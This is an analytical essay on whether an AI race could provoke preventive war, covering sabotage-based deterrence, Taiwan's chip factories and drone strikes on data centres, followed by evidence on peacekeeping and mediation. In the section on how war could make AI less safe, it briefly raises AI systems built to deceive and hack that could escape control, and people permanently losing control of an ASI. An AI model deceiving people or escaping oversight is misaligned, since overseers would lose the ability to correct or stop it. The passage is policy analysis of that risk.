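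Suppose A's chance of winning will stay at 0.7 unless B builds an ASI, which would reduce it to zero. If A's losses from a war now would be 0.1, A attacks only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to succeed. If its losses would be 0.3, A has to be more than 75 per cent sure. If they would be above 0.4, A waits even if it is certain that B will succeed. These invented figures illustrate why a state that fears a rival's ASI will attack only if it also expects its losses from the war to be low enough.

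AI is now advancing fast enough for a small delay to matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. At that pace, a developer with a six-month lead over a rival would have models that could handle tasks about three times as long, and a one-year lead would increase that to about ten times. Nobody knows how much military power such a lead would provide.

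China seems more likely than the United States to fear falling behind, because it has less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, so the national gap could be smaller or larger. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

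The leading state could also be the attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. They judged preventive war unlikely, but more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A state with the only AGI is like A in the two-period example because it is as strong as it will ever be relative to its rivals and expects them to catch up.

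In an August 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, Jacob Stokes wrote that the United States should consider striking China's data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI. But according to CNAS's summary (CNAS, 2026), the report also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A country would first have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, which might give others time to respond.

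### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments could use the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. They expect a state to sabotage any AI project that might give a rival lasting dominance. It could start by secretly degrading a training run, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If governments knew their rivals would do this, they would have little reason to race. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

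Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the proposal assumes ASI would bring world domination. If ASI brought only a large economic advantage, few governments would risk nuclear war to stop it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot reliably observe each other's AI progress. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the algorithm running inside it, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that mutual threats would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

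The threat's credibility is also in doubt. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, argues that the threat is not credible because neither China nor the United States could do enough damage to the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons. Secret sabotage is easier, but often only causes a delay. Around 2010, the American-Israeli computer worm Stuxnet destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months. AI developers can also keep copies of a trained model in several places, so destroying a data centre may leave the model intact.

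Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if companies learned to stop spies and hackers, missiles would be the only threat left. A government that discovered a rival's breakthrough would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* to make the whole American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve too little to be worth trying. Their approach depends on protecting the industry against missiles as well as hackers, because protection against hackers alone would create the problem Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe.

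Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. The threat of sabotage would exist whether or not anyone planned for it, so governments could at least try to make it predictable. This is a fair argument for hotlines and clear warnings, but they would not make hidden progress easier to see.

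### How Taiwan could supply the place and the pretext

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. A government that attacked a rival's data centres without warning would struggle to justify it, but Chinese leaders would not have to mention AI to justify a war over Taiwan. They already have a claim to the island, a law that authorises force and an army that has prepared for such a war.

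Something similar happened in 1914. German generals expected the Russian army to become too strong for Germany by about 1917. The German foreign secretary later wrote that Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war before then. Russia's railways and new regiments gave Germany no pretext for war, but the murder in Sarajevo gave its ally Austria-Hungary a pretext to attack Serbia, an old enemy. Historians disagree about how much fear of Russia's growing strength influenced German decisions in July. If it was decisive, the war required both the Balkan dispute and the shift in power.

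Taiwan's chip factories directly connect competition over AI with the old dispute over Taiwan. According to a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips in 2019, and South Korea had the rest. Taiwan's share has probably fallen, because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, has also made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024. But TSMC still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that a large share of the world's advanced chips still comes from there.

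Many Taiwanese politicians call Taiwan's chip factories a "silicon shield", because China's electronics industry depends on their chips and the United States has an extra reason to defend the island. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of the world's annual output. Chinese troops could not simply restart captured factories, which need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and engineers willing to work.

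The opposite argument is that China could gain by destroying or blockading Taiwan's chip factories. Since 2022, the United States has restricted Chinese access to the best AI chips, many of which TSMC makes for Nvidia. Huawei gets its AI chips mainly from factories in mainland China. So if Taiwan's factories stopped, American AI developers would lose more than Chinese ones. Export controls that slow China's AI may weaken the protection Taiwan gets from its factories.

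An attack on the factories would take effect slowly, though, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running for years. Chinese leaders who expected an American ASI within months could not stop it by blockading Taiwan. A blockade would make more sense if they expected the race to last a decade. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than TSMC, which was founded in 1987, so the chips seem more likely to influence when China attacks than whether it wants Taiwan.

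Advanced chips could also make a compromise harder. Powell considers disputes over territory that is a source of military power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. In these models, the two sides can keep bargaining through a series of small concessions that change the balance of power gradually, but a single concession that changes it abruptly can lead to war. Giving up control over TSMC's exports could be such a concession if advanced chips proved decisive in a race for ASI.

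### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

The war with Iran has shown that data centres are now military targets. On 1 March 2026, the day after the first American and Israeli strikes, Iran sent drones against American data centres in the Gulf, according to MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division confirmed damage to two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. In September the division said it could not restore the Bahrain facility or one of its data zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

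Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed in July that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon has confirmed war damage but not that strike.

These attacks hit ordinary cloud services in a war that had already begun. There is no public evidence that Iran was trying to slow the development of advanced AI, so the attacks are not examples of preventive war. They show that drones can put an expensive data centre out of use for more than six months. But Amazon's customers could move their data to other regions, which is the kind of resilience Frelinger and Mueller recommend. Developers of the largest AI models would have fewer alternatives, because few sites have enough chips and electricity to train one.

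The attacks could still affect where companies build data centres. The Emirates had planned a 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI taking a fifth of the capacity. OpenAI had not signed a lease by mid-September, and the deal appeared to have stalled. Data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia are much harder to reach with drones, though in 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

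### How war could make AI less safe

War, or the fear of it, could also make AI itself more dangerous. Testing a new system takes time, and a government that expects an attack may not want to wait. Suppose six months of testing reduces the chance of a disastrous failure from 5 to 1 per cent, and that losing a race to a rival would be equally bad. In peacetime, the delay adds a 3 per cent chance of losing, so the total risk with testing is about 4 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without it. If war raises the chance of losing during the delay to 10 per cent, the total risk with testing rises to about 11 per cent. A government trying to minimise the total risk would then skip testing, even though this makes a disastrous failure five times as likely.

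That calculation changes if a failed ASI would be worse than losing a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that people could permanently lose control of such a system, which would be a defeat for both sides. Leaders who believed this would have a strong reason to test the system even during a war, but any who dismissed it would be putting everyone else at risk.

Some of the competitive pressure exists even without a war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Patell and Guest add that fear of an American lead could push other governments into more reckless development. In 2024 an American congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues see no sign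 yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, but worry that American policy could change that.

War would also influence what developers build. Armed forces want systems that can deceive enemies, break into networks and keep fighting under attack. Those abilities would make an AI hardest to stop if it escaped control. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own state rather than humanity, and fear that rivals which put less emphasis on power would lose influence. Draper also fears armed forces using a "young" ASI.

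*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) also show why racing is dangerous. Those assumptions are that ASI would provide a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the race ends, and the winner may still lose control of the system it builds.

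A large war might instead slow AI down. If fighting stopped production in Taiwan, developers everywhere would have fewer new chips, and safety researchers might gain time. Armed forces also have reason to test their weapons, since an unreliable one can kill the people using it. How much less safe war makes AI probably depends on whether it destroys the chip supply faster than it increases pressure to rush AI development.

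### Would leaders see a decisive lead coming?

Leaders start a preventive war only if they expect to lose a lot of power otherwise. Rendall and colleagues think many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they had direct evidence of it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American AI closely, partly through espionage, but notes that many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they might recognise the danger too late to attack.

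Even well-placed observers struggle to show how fast AI is advancing. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers, so a foreign government would have to guess at that evidence or steal it.

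Uncertainty about a rival's military build-up can raise the risk of war. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that preventive war requires some uncertainty about whether a build-up is under way. If everyone could see a state starting one, the threat of attack would deter it. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is an example, since American leaders attacked partly to stop weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. AI progress is at least as easy to misjudge as a weapons programme, and most of it also has civilian uses.

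Experts disagree about whether a faster AI race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues in her volume with colleagues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a fast and open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but Anthropic's redactions suggest that the leading developers have reasons to keep their most important results secret.

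Uncertainty can also give states room to bargain, which would undermine the assumption that they cannot negotiate over the growth of AI. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could build commitments to other countries' sovereignty into its AI systems and the rules for using them. A rival would not trust such measures if it were convinced that an American ASI was coming and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's government. But a rival unsure on either point might need much less reassurance to stay at peace. However, a government that made such a promise could change its mind once it had overwhelming power, or voters could replace it.

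### Would nuclear forces survive it?

Fearon, whose model underlies the case for preventive war, doubts that AGI would give a state much reason to fight one. In the same volume as Kreps and Brundage, he argues that a state with AGI would still be vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. To prevent retaliation, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, with thousands of machines working as planned in an attack it could never fully rehearse. Its rival could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or hide weapons elsewhere.

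Missile defences would face similar difficulties. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could avoid them. A country that feared for its deterrent could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. Even a much richer enemy could not then invade safely. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by its larger neighbours or the United States.

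If Fearon is right, *p*2 in the two-period example never falls to zero for a nuclear power, and a preventive war would still be enormously destructive. The argument is less reassuring about disputes on the edge of a great power's territory, such as Taiwan. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the side willing to run more risk may win, and how much each side cares about the issue can matter as much as its strength. By improving targeting, AI could also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war, or help the defenders hit an invasion fleet.

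Rendall and colleagues caution that people may be as unable to imagine a superintelligence's methods as gorillas are to imagine ours. Fearon considers that kind of argument almost useless for policy, since anyone can make up an ability that defeats every defence. He also accepts that his own argument would fail if AI could control people's minds. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, raises the more practical difficulty that leaders act on what they believe. If they wrongly feared a disarming strike, they might take the risky steps with their nuclear forces that Posen described, which would make a crisis over an old dispute more dangerous.

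### Power shifts that passed without war

Many states have let a rival overtake them without going to war. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison identified 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. Other scholars dispute his choice of cases, and neither of the two that began after the 1930s has led to war. The Soviet Union did not attack the West as its power collapsed after 1985, although it had thousands of nuclear weapons and good reason to expect further decline.

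Such cases are hard to turn into a reliable rate. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, explain that researchers have to measure what leaders expected to happen, but most datasets record only what happened. A government may have stayed at peace because it failed to see its decline coming, or because it saw the decline and decided that war would be worse.

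Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer parallel to attacks on AI projects. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. American leaders considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s but let China test its first bomb in 1964. Soviet officials hinted at a similar attack in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, but did not carry it out. While it had a nuclear monopoly, the United States also rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons programme, but they were already at war with Germany. No great power has started a war to stop another's nuclear programme, which suggests that a war to stop an AI programme is also unlikely.

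ASI might be a greater threat than the bomb was, because a country could restore the balance by building its own bomb but might never catch up with a rival's ASI. Restraint would then be less certain, but still possible. The peaceful rise of the United States around 1900 also suggests that old disputes matter during a shift in power. Between 1895 and 1903, Britain settled quarrels with the Americans over the borders of Venezuela and Alaska and a canal across Central America, mostly by giving way. British leaders were more worried about Germany and had a vulnerable colony in Canada, so they may have settled these disputes because they already wanted peace. Even so, the settlements left the two governments with fewer reasons to fight while American power was growing.

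## Does peace-building prevent wars?

There is good evidence that peacekeepers make another civil war less likely after fighting has stopped. The evidence for mediation, border settlements and reconstruction is weaker, and very little of it comes from disputes between great powers. How far peace-building protects against a global war therefore depends on whether it can work in the few conflicts where great powers oppose each other.

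### Five kinds of peace-building

The obstacles to peace in Fearon's model include poor information, distrust and a tempting chance of victory. Different tools deal with different obstacles:

| Tool | What it is meant to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | What each side knows about the other, and which deals they consider | Pakistan's talks with the United States and Iran in 2026 |
| Peacekeeping | The cost of breaking a ceasefire, and the fear that the other side will break it first | United Nations (UN) troops in Cyprus since 1964 |
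| Terms of an agreement | What each side can do to the other after the fighting stops | Power-sharing in Northern Ireland |
| Border settlement | Whether a claim to territory remains | Peru and Ecuador in 1998 |
| Reconstruction | What people would lose by going back to war | Jobs and training for former fighters in Sierra Leone |

Peace-builders usually combine these tools, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. Peru and Ecuador fought over their border in 1941, 1981 and 1995. After the 1995 war, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and the United States mediated and sent observers. The two presidents signed a border agreement in 1998, and the countries have not fought since.

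### Does peace last longer with peacekeepers?

The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna tested this in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), using 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars that had each killed more than 1,000 people. UN or other peacekeepers were present in 41 of them. By the end of 1999, the same enemies had gone back to war in 47 of the 115.

In a simple comparison, peacekeepers appear to make little difference to whether war returns. It returned in 39 per cent of the cases with peacekeepers and 42 per cent of those without. For UN missions, the figures were 43 per cent with a mission and 40 per cent without.

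Comparing ceasefires with and without peacekeepers can understate the effect of peacekeeping, because peacekeepers may go to harder cases. Suppose that, without peacekeepers, 100 fragile ceasefires each have a 60 per cent chance of failing and 100 solid ones each have a 20 per cent chance. Peacekeepers go to 80 of the fragile ones and 20 of the solid ones, and halve the risk wherever they go. War then returns in 26 per cent of the cases with peacekeepers and 28 per cent of those without, a difference of only two percentage points even though peacekeepers halved the risk.

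Fortna found signs that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is harder to keep. They went to more than 78 per cent of the wars that ended in an informal truce, which leaves both sides able to fight again, but only 11 per cent of those that one side won. Peacekeepers were no more likely to go where the enemies had signed a peace treaty.

To allow for such differences, Fortna used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the risk that peace will fail at a given time if it has lasted until then. The factors included how the war had ended, how many people it had killed, how long it had lasted and how developed the country was. After 1989, the risk of a new war was 68 per cent lower while peacekeepers were present. When only UN missions were counted, it was about 50 per cent lower. A country with a 10 per cent risk each year without peacekeepers would have a 41 per cent chance of a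 new war within five years. Halving the yearly risk would lower that chance to 23 per cent, and a 68 per cent reduction would lower it to 15 per cent.

The estimate is imprecise because the model includes only 51 cases from after 1989. Given Fortna's standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 89 per cent. Over the whole period since 1947, the estimated reduction was about a third, which could be due to chance.

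These figures exclude any effect peacekeepers have on peace after they leave. When Fortna included that effect, the reduction after 1989 rose to 84 per cent. However, this method can overstate the effect of peacekeeping, because a ceasefire that collapses in its first weeks may never get a mission.

Fortna also compared kinds of mission after 1989:

| Kind of mission | Number of cases | Reduction in the risk of war while present |
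|---|---|---|
| Unarmed observers | 7 | 81% |
| Lightly armed troops | 8 | 86% |
| Troops with civilian staff who monitor elections or train police | 7 | 53% |
| Better-armed troops who may impose peace without consent | 12 | 43% |

With so few missions of each kind, the ranking is unreliable.

In an interview with Legatis (2011), *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works*, Fortna said that peacekeepers give each side more to lose by returning to war and ease each side's fears about the other's intentions. Both effects can restrain an army even when the peacekeepers are lightly armed. A rebel commander who sees an army truck near the ceasefire line may think an attack has begun, but an observer can inspect the truck and report that it is carrying food. A government may also hesitate to attack if peacekeepers would identify it as the aggressor and donors would then cut its aid.

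### How strong is the case for cause and effect?

Fortna's controls account only for differences that researchers can measure. Most peacekeepers need the consent of the warring parties, and parties that consent may already be more ready for peace than those that refuse.

Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti's *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008) compared conflicts that received a UN mission with similar conflicts that did not. It found that UN missions made peace last longer after a civil war, but missions that arrived during a war had no clear effect on how soon it ended. Matching similar cases makes the result depend less on the form of the statistical model, but it cannot remove hidden differences in the will to make peace.

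The size of a mission also seems to matter. *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and duration post civil conflict peace* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2016) used records of UN personnel and found that larger numbers of troops made renewed civil war less likely. Adding police or observers did not have the same effect. This suggests that peacekeepers work partly by protecting each side from the other, which unarmed observers cannot do.

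The main study of wars between states is Fortna's *Interstate Peacekeeping* (2004), which also allows for peacekeepers being sent to harder cases. It found that peacekeepers help even the deadliest enemies avoid another war. This finding is more relevant to the risk of a great-power war than the research on civil wars is, but none of the missions separated two great powers.

Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the statistical research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and thought researchers should now study how, when and why peacekeeping works, rather than whether it does. All three had spent years studying the subject, and Fortna was partly reviewing her own findings, but other researchers have reached similar results with different data. Sam Ratner, who summarised the review for the magazine Inkstick, reports especially wide agreement that peacekeepers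 reduce violence against civilians.

### What could a larger UN effort achieve?

Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, tried to estimate the combined effect of peacekeeping on conflict. Earlier studies usually measured one effect, such as how long peace lasts. But a mission that shortens a war may also keep it from spreading to a neighbouring country, which then has a lower risk of war for years.

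*U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective* (2018) is the researchers' own summary of a study that used a statistical model, fitted to conflicts from 1960 to 2013, to simulate the years from 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. The researchers estimate that if the UN had stopped peacekeeping in 2001, three or four more countries would have been in a major conflict by 2013. In the most ambitious scenario, the UN sent large missions with strong mandates to most conflicts, and two or three countries had major conflicts in 2013 instead of the actual six. This policy would have cost about $17 billion a year, roughly twice what the UN was spending on peacekeeping in 2018.

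Compared with no peacekeeping, the ambitious policy would have cost about $200 billion over 13 years and prevented about 150,000 direct deaths. That is about $1.3 million per death prevented, far more than the several thousand dollars the best health charities need to save a life. But this estimate excludes deaths from hunger and disease, as well as the economic damage of war. Including them would make peacekeeping look much more cost-effective, though how much more is uncertain.

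The simulation's weakest assumption is that the UN could have sent the missions. The six countries were Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. Russia was protecting the Syrian government in the UN Security Council, and Pakistan was very unlikely to accept foreign peacekeepers with a strong mandate on its territory. Fortna found that countries with large armies, including Nigeria and India, have resisted peacekeeping in their civil wars while sending troops to missions elsewhere. The model is based mostly on data from countries that accepted peacekeepers, so its predictions for countries that would refuse them are much less reliable.

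Hegre and colleagues also found that mainly the more ambitious missions reduced conflict, but in Fortna's table, observers and lightly armed troops did best. The studies cover different periods, and Hegre and colleagues included ongoing wars. Small missions may also go to calmer places. The evidence that peacekeeping works on average is therefore stronger than the evidence on which kind of mission to send.

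### Mediation that does not last

A mediator can carry messages, suggest terms, or pressure the parties with threats and rewards. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley argued in *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) that mediation helps stop fighting but often leaves a peace that breaks down later, especially when the mediator relies on pressure.

Fearon's model shows why. In the earlier example, both sides would accept any deal that gave A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the territory. Suppose a mediator threatens each side with sanctions as bad for it as losing 0.1 of the territory if it goes back to war. The range of acceptable deals widens to between 0.4 and 0.85, and the two sides might settle on 0.45 for A. If the mediator then loses interest and drops the threat, A has a reason to break the deal, because it can expect 0.5 from a war.

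Pressure can work if the mediator stays involved. The United States brokered peace between Egypt and Israel in 1979 and has given both countries large amounts of aid ever since. American soldiers are part of an observer force in the Sinai. The arrangement is expensive, but the two countries, which fought four wars between 1948 and 1973, have fought none since.

Indonesia's war with separatists in the province of Aceh shows how much the terms and timing of a peace agreement matter. A mediated ceasefire collapsed in 2003 after a few months. The former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari mediated a second agreement in 2005, after a tsunami devastated Aceh. The rebels gave up their demand for independence in return for self-government, and the peace has lasted. The tsunami and a new Indonesian government probably contributed as much as the mediator.

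If mediators take on the most stubborn disputes, many of their agreements will fail even when they do their job well, which makes it harder to judge mediation by how often agreements fail. Even a temporary peace has value when nuclear-armed states are fighting. The May 2025 ceasefire between India and Pakistan left the dispute over Kashmir unresolved, but it stopped the fighting before either country could launch a larger attack.

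### Agreements, borders and reconstruction

Enemies in a civil war find it especially hard to trust an agreement, because at least one side has to disarm. Barbara Walter reported in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars. Negotiations were much more likely to succeed if an outside power promised to protect both sides while they disarmed.

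The wording of a peace agreement seems to matter less than its supporters hope. Fortna's estimates suggest that peace treaties after civil wars reduce the risk of another war, but the effect could be due to chance. Research by Desirée Nilsson, cited in *Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017), found that including every rebel group does not necessarily make a deal last longer. The extra groups may sign because they expect a share of power, and fight again if they do not get it.

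Settled borders have a better record. Andrew Owsiak's *Signing Up for Peace* (2012) examined neighbouring states from 1816 to 2001 and found fewer militarised disputes between those that had settled their whole border by agreement. Friendly neighbours may find it easier to settle a border, so the agreement may not explain all of the difference.

China and Russia are the most relevant case because of the deadly clashes on their border in 1969. They settled most of the border in 1991 and the last disputed islands in 2004. The settlement was partly a result of relations that had been improving since the 1980s. But it also removed a place where a patrol could start a crisis between two nuclear powers, which would be useful if they became rivals again.

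A border ruling does little if one side ignores it. Ethiopia and Eritrea fought from 1998 to 2000, then agreed to accept an independent commission's decision on their border. In 2002 the commission awarded Eritrea the town of Badme, where the war had begun. Ethiopia refused to hand it over, and the two armies faced each other for another 16 years.

In *Post-Conflict Risks* (2008), Paul Collier, Anke Hoeffler and Måns Söderbom found that economic growth substantially reduces the chance of another civil war, but only over many years. They found no such benefit from elections. Doubling what the UN spent on peacekeeping in a country reduced its risk of renewed war from 40 to 31 per cent. They concluded that an outside military presence has to keep the peace while the economy recovers.

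### Would some wars be better left to end in victory?

The military strategist Edward Luttwak argued in *Give War a Chance* (1999) that outsiders often prolong wars by stopping them too early. A ceasefire lets exhausted armies rest, recruit and rearm. If outsiders stayed away, one side would win or both would tire, and the resulting peace would last.

Fortna's data partly support Luttwak. Over the whole period, the risk of another war was 70 to 90 per cent lower after one side won than after an informal truce, though the estimate for the years after 1989 could be due to chance. In Sri Lanka, for example, the army destroyed the Tamil Tigers, a separatist movement, in 2009, and the war has not restarted. But a UN panel reported that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the last months of fighting.

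Outsiders also cannot bring about a victory just by withholding peacekeepers. In many civil wars neither side can win, often because foreign governments are arming both. When no victory is in sight, fighting is more likely to resume if outsiders leave the parties alone. Among the 39 wars without a clear winner in Fortna's post-1989 cases, fighting resumed in half of those without UN peacekeepers and in about a third of those with them.

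Luttwak's advice is most dangerous when a great power would have to accept the defeat of its ally, as China would have had to in Korea in 1950.

### Can outsiders build peace?

*The Trouble with the Congo* (2010), by the political scientist Séverine Autesserre, draws on long fieldwork in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It argues that foreign peace-builders concentrated on national leaders and elections, while much of the killing grew out of local quarrels over land, cattle and village power that a deal in the capital could not settle. Autesserre's later work describes foreign staff who live in guarded compounds, rarely speak the local language and leave after a year or two.

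Autesserre wants residents to lead peace work and foreigners to support them, so she is mainly arguing for changing how missions work. Her argument is compatible with Fortna's results, because a mission can halve the risk of a new national war while doing little about murders over grazing land. Local peace-builders also need diplomats who can stop a neighbouring state from sending weapons, which they cannot do themselves.

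Peacekeeping may also reduce the pressure to settle a dispute, because politicians have less need to make painful concessions when soldiers keep a ceasefire line quiet. The former UN secretary-general Boutros Boutros-Ghali thought that peacekeeping creates opportunities for peacemaking, but *Peacekeeping: A Barrier to Durable Peace?* calls such views "wishful thinking more than reality". Cyprus is still divided after more than sixty years of peacekeeping, but few people have died in fighting there since 1974, so the mission can still count as a success.

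### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

UN peacekeeping is shrinking while the world has more armed conflicts than in any year since 1946. According to SIPRI's *Developments and trends in peace operations, 2025* (2026), the UN had 53,007 people in its peace operations in December 2025, 18 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Peace operations run by all organisations, including the UN, had 78,633 people, just over half the number in 2016 and the fewest in at least 25 years. About 70 per cent of them were in sub-Saharan Africa, which also had the largest cuts.

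Peacekeeping troop numbers fell in 2025 mainly because large donors paid late or not at all, according to Defense News' *Peacekeeping troop numbers fall to lowest in at least 25 years* (2026). In September 2026 an American official said that more than a quarter of the world's peacekeepers were being sent home, IANS reported in *US touts $1 billion in UN cuts* (2026). The official did not say which missions would lose troops or over what period, so the figure may include some of the troops already lost in 2025.

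The UN's peacekeeping budget for the year from July 2026 is $5.1 billion, which the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* describes as 10 per cent less than the year before. *General Assembly approves $5.4 billion UN peacekeeping budget for 2025-2026* (Mishra, 2025) reports that the Assembly originally approved $5.38 billion for that earlier year, which would make the cut only about 5 per cent. The 10 per cent figure probably includes money that the Assembly added later, since *Trump administration touts more than $1B in UN budget cuts* (Lachter, 2026) reports that the American government puts the reduction at $550 million.

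The UN's regular budget, which pays for many of its envoys and mediators, has also fallen, to $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7 per cent less than in 2025. The UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January. But Navarro (2026), in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, points out that a smaller budget does not solve the UN's financial problem if members still fail to pay their share. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, expected the United States to owe about $1.8 billion by the end of 2026 if it paid nothing more, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

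An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. If the UN approved a budget of 100 but members paid only 80, it could spend only 80. The rule treated the other 20 as unspent money and required the UN to deduct it from members' next bills. On another budget of 100, members were then billed only 80, and if they again left a fifth unpaid, the UN received 64. In mid-2026 the General Assembly suspended the rule for a four-year trial, so the UN will return unspent money only if it received it. Ramanathan said this would leave the UN with more than $1.2 billion in extra cash over the next 12 months, but suggested that it solved only part of the problem.

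American officials say they want the UN to do less and concentrate on ending conflicts. Adebajo (2026), in *UN peacekeeping in crisis*, argues that the American government's attacks have kept the UN from doing that. Some cuts may do little harm, since a mission can be larger than it needs to be. But if cutting a mission's spending has the opposite effect to increasing it, a rough estimate from Collier and colleagues' result is that a cut of a quarter would raise a country's risk of renewed war from 40 to about 44 per cent. A sudden withdrawal could be worse, because each side would have to guess what the other would do without peacekeepers there.

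### AI forecasts and AI mediators

AI might help peace-builders act earlier or find terms that both sides could accept. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used machine learning on millions of news articles to forecast armed conflict. Recent violence was the best predictor of future violence, so the forecasts were most accurate for countries that diplomats already had reason to watch. News reports gave some warning about countries that had long been at peace, where early prevention would be most useful, but with many more false alarms.

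*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports the best-known test of AI mediation. More than 5,000 people in Britain discussed political questions in small groups, and a language model drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. The human mediators were participants without professional training. Unlike the sides in a war, the people in the groups had no armies and no reason to lie about how hard they would fight.

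No trial appears to have shown that an AI tool prevented or shortened a war. Better forecasts would also be of limited use if governments lacked the peacekeepers or the will to respond. For example, the UN had warnings before the Rwandan genocide of 1994, but it reduced its force there after the killing began.

### When great powers are involved

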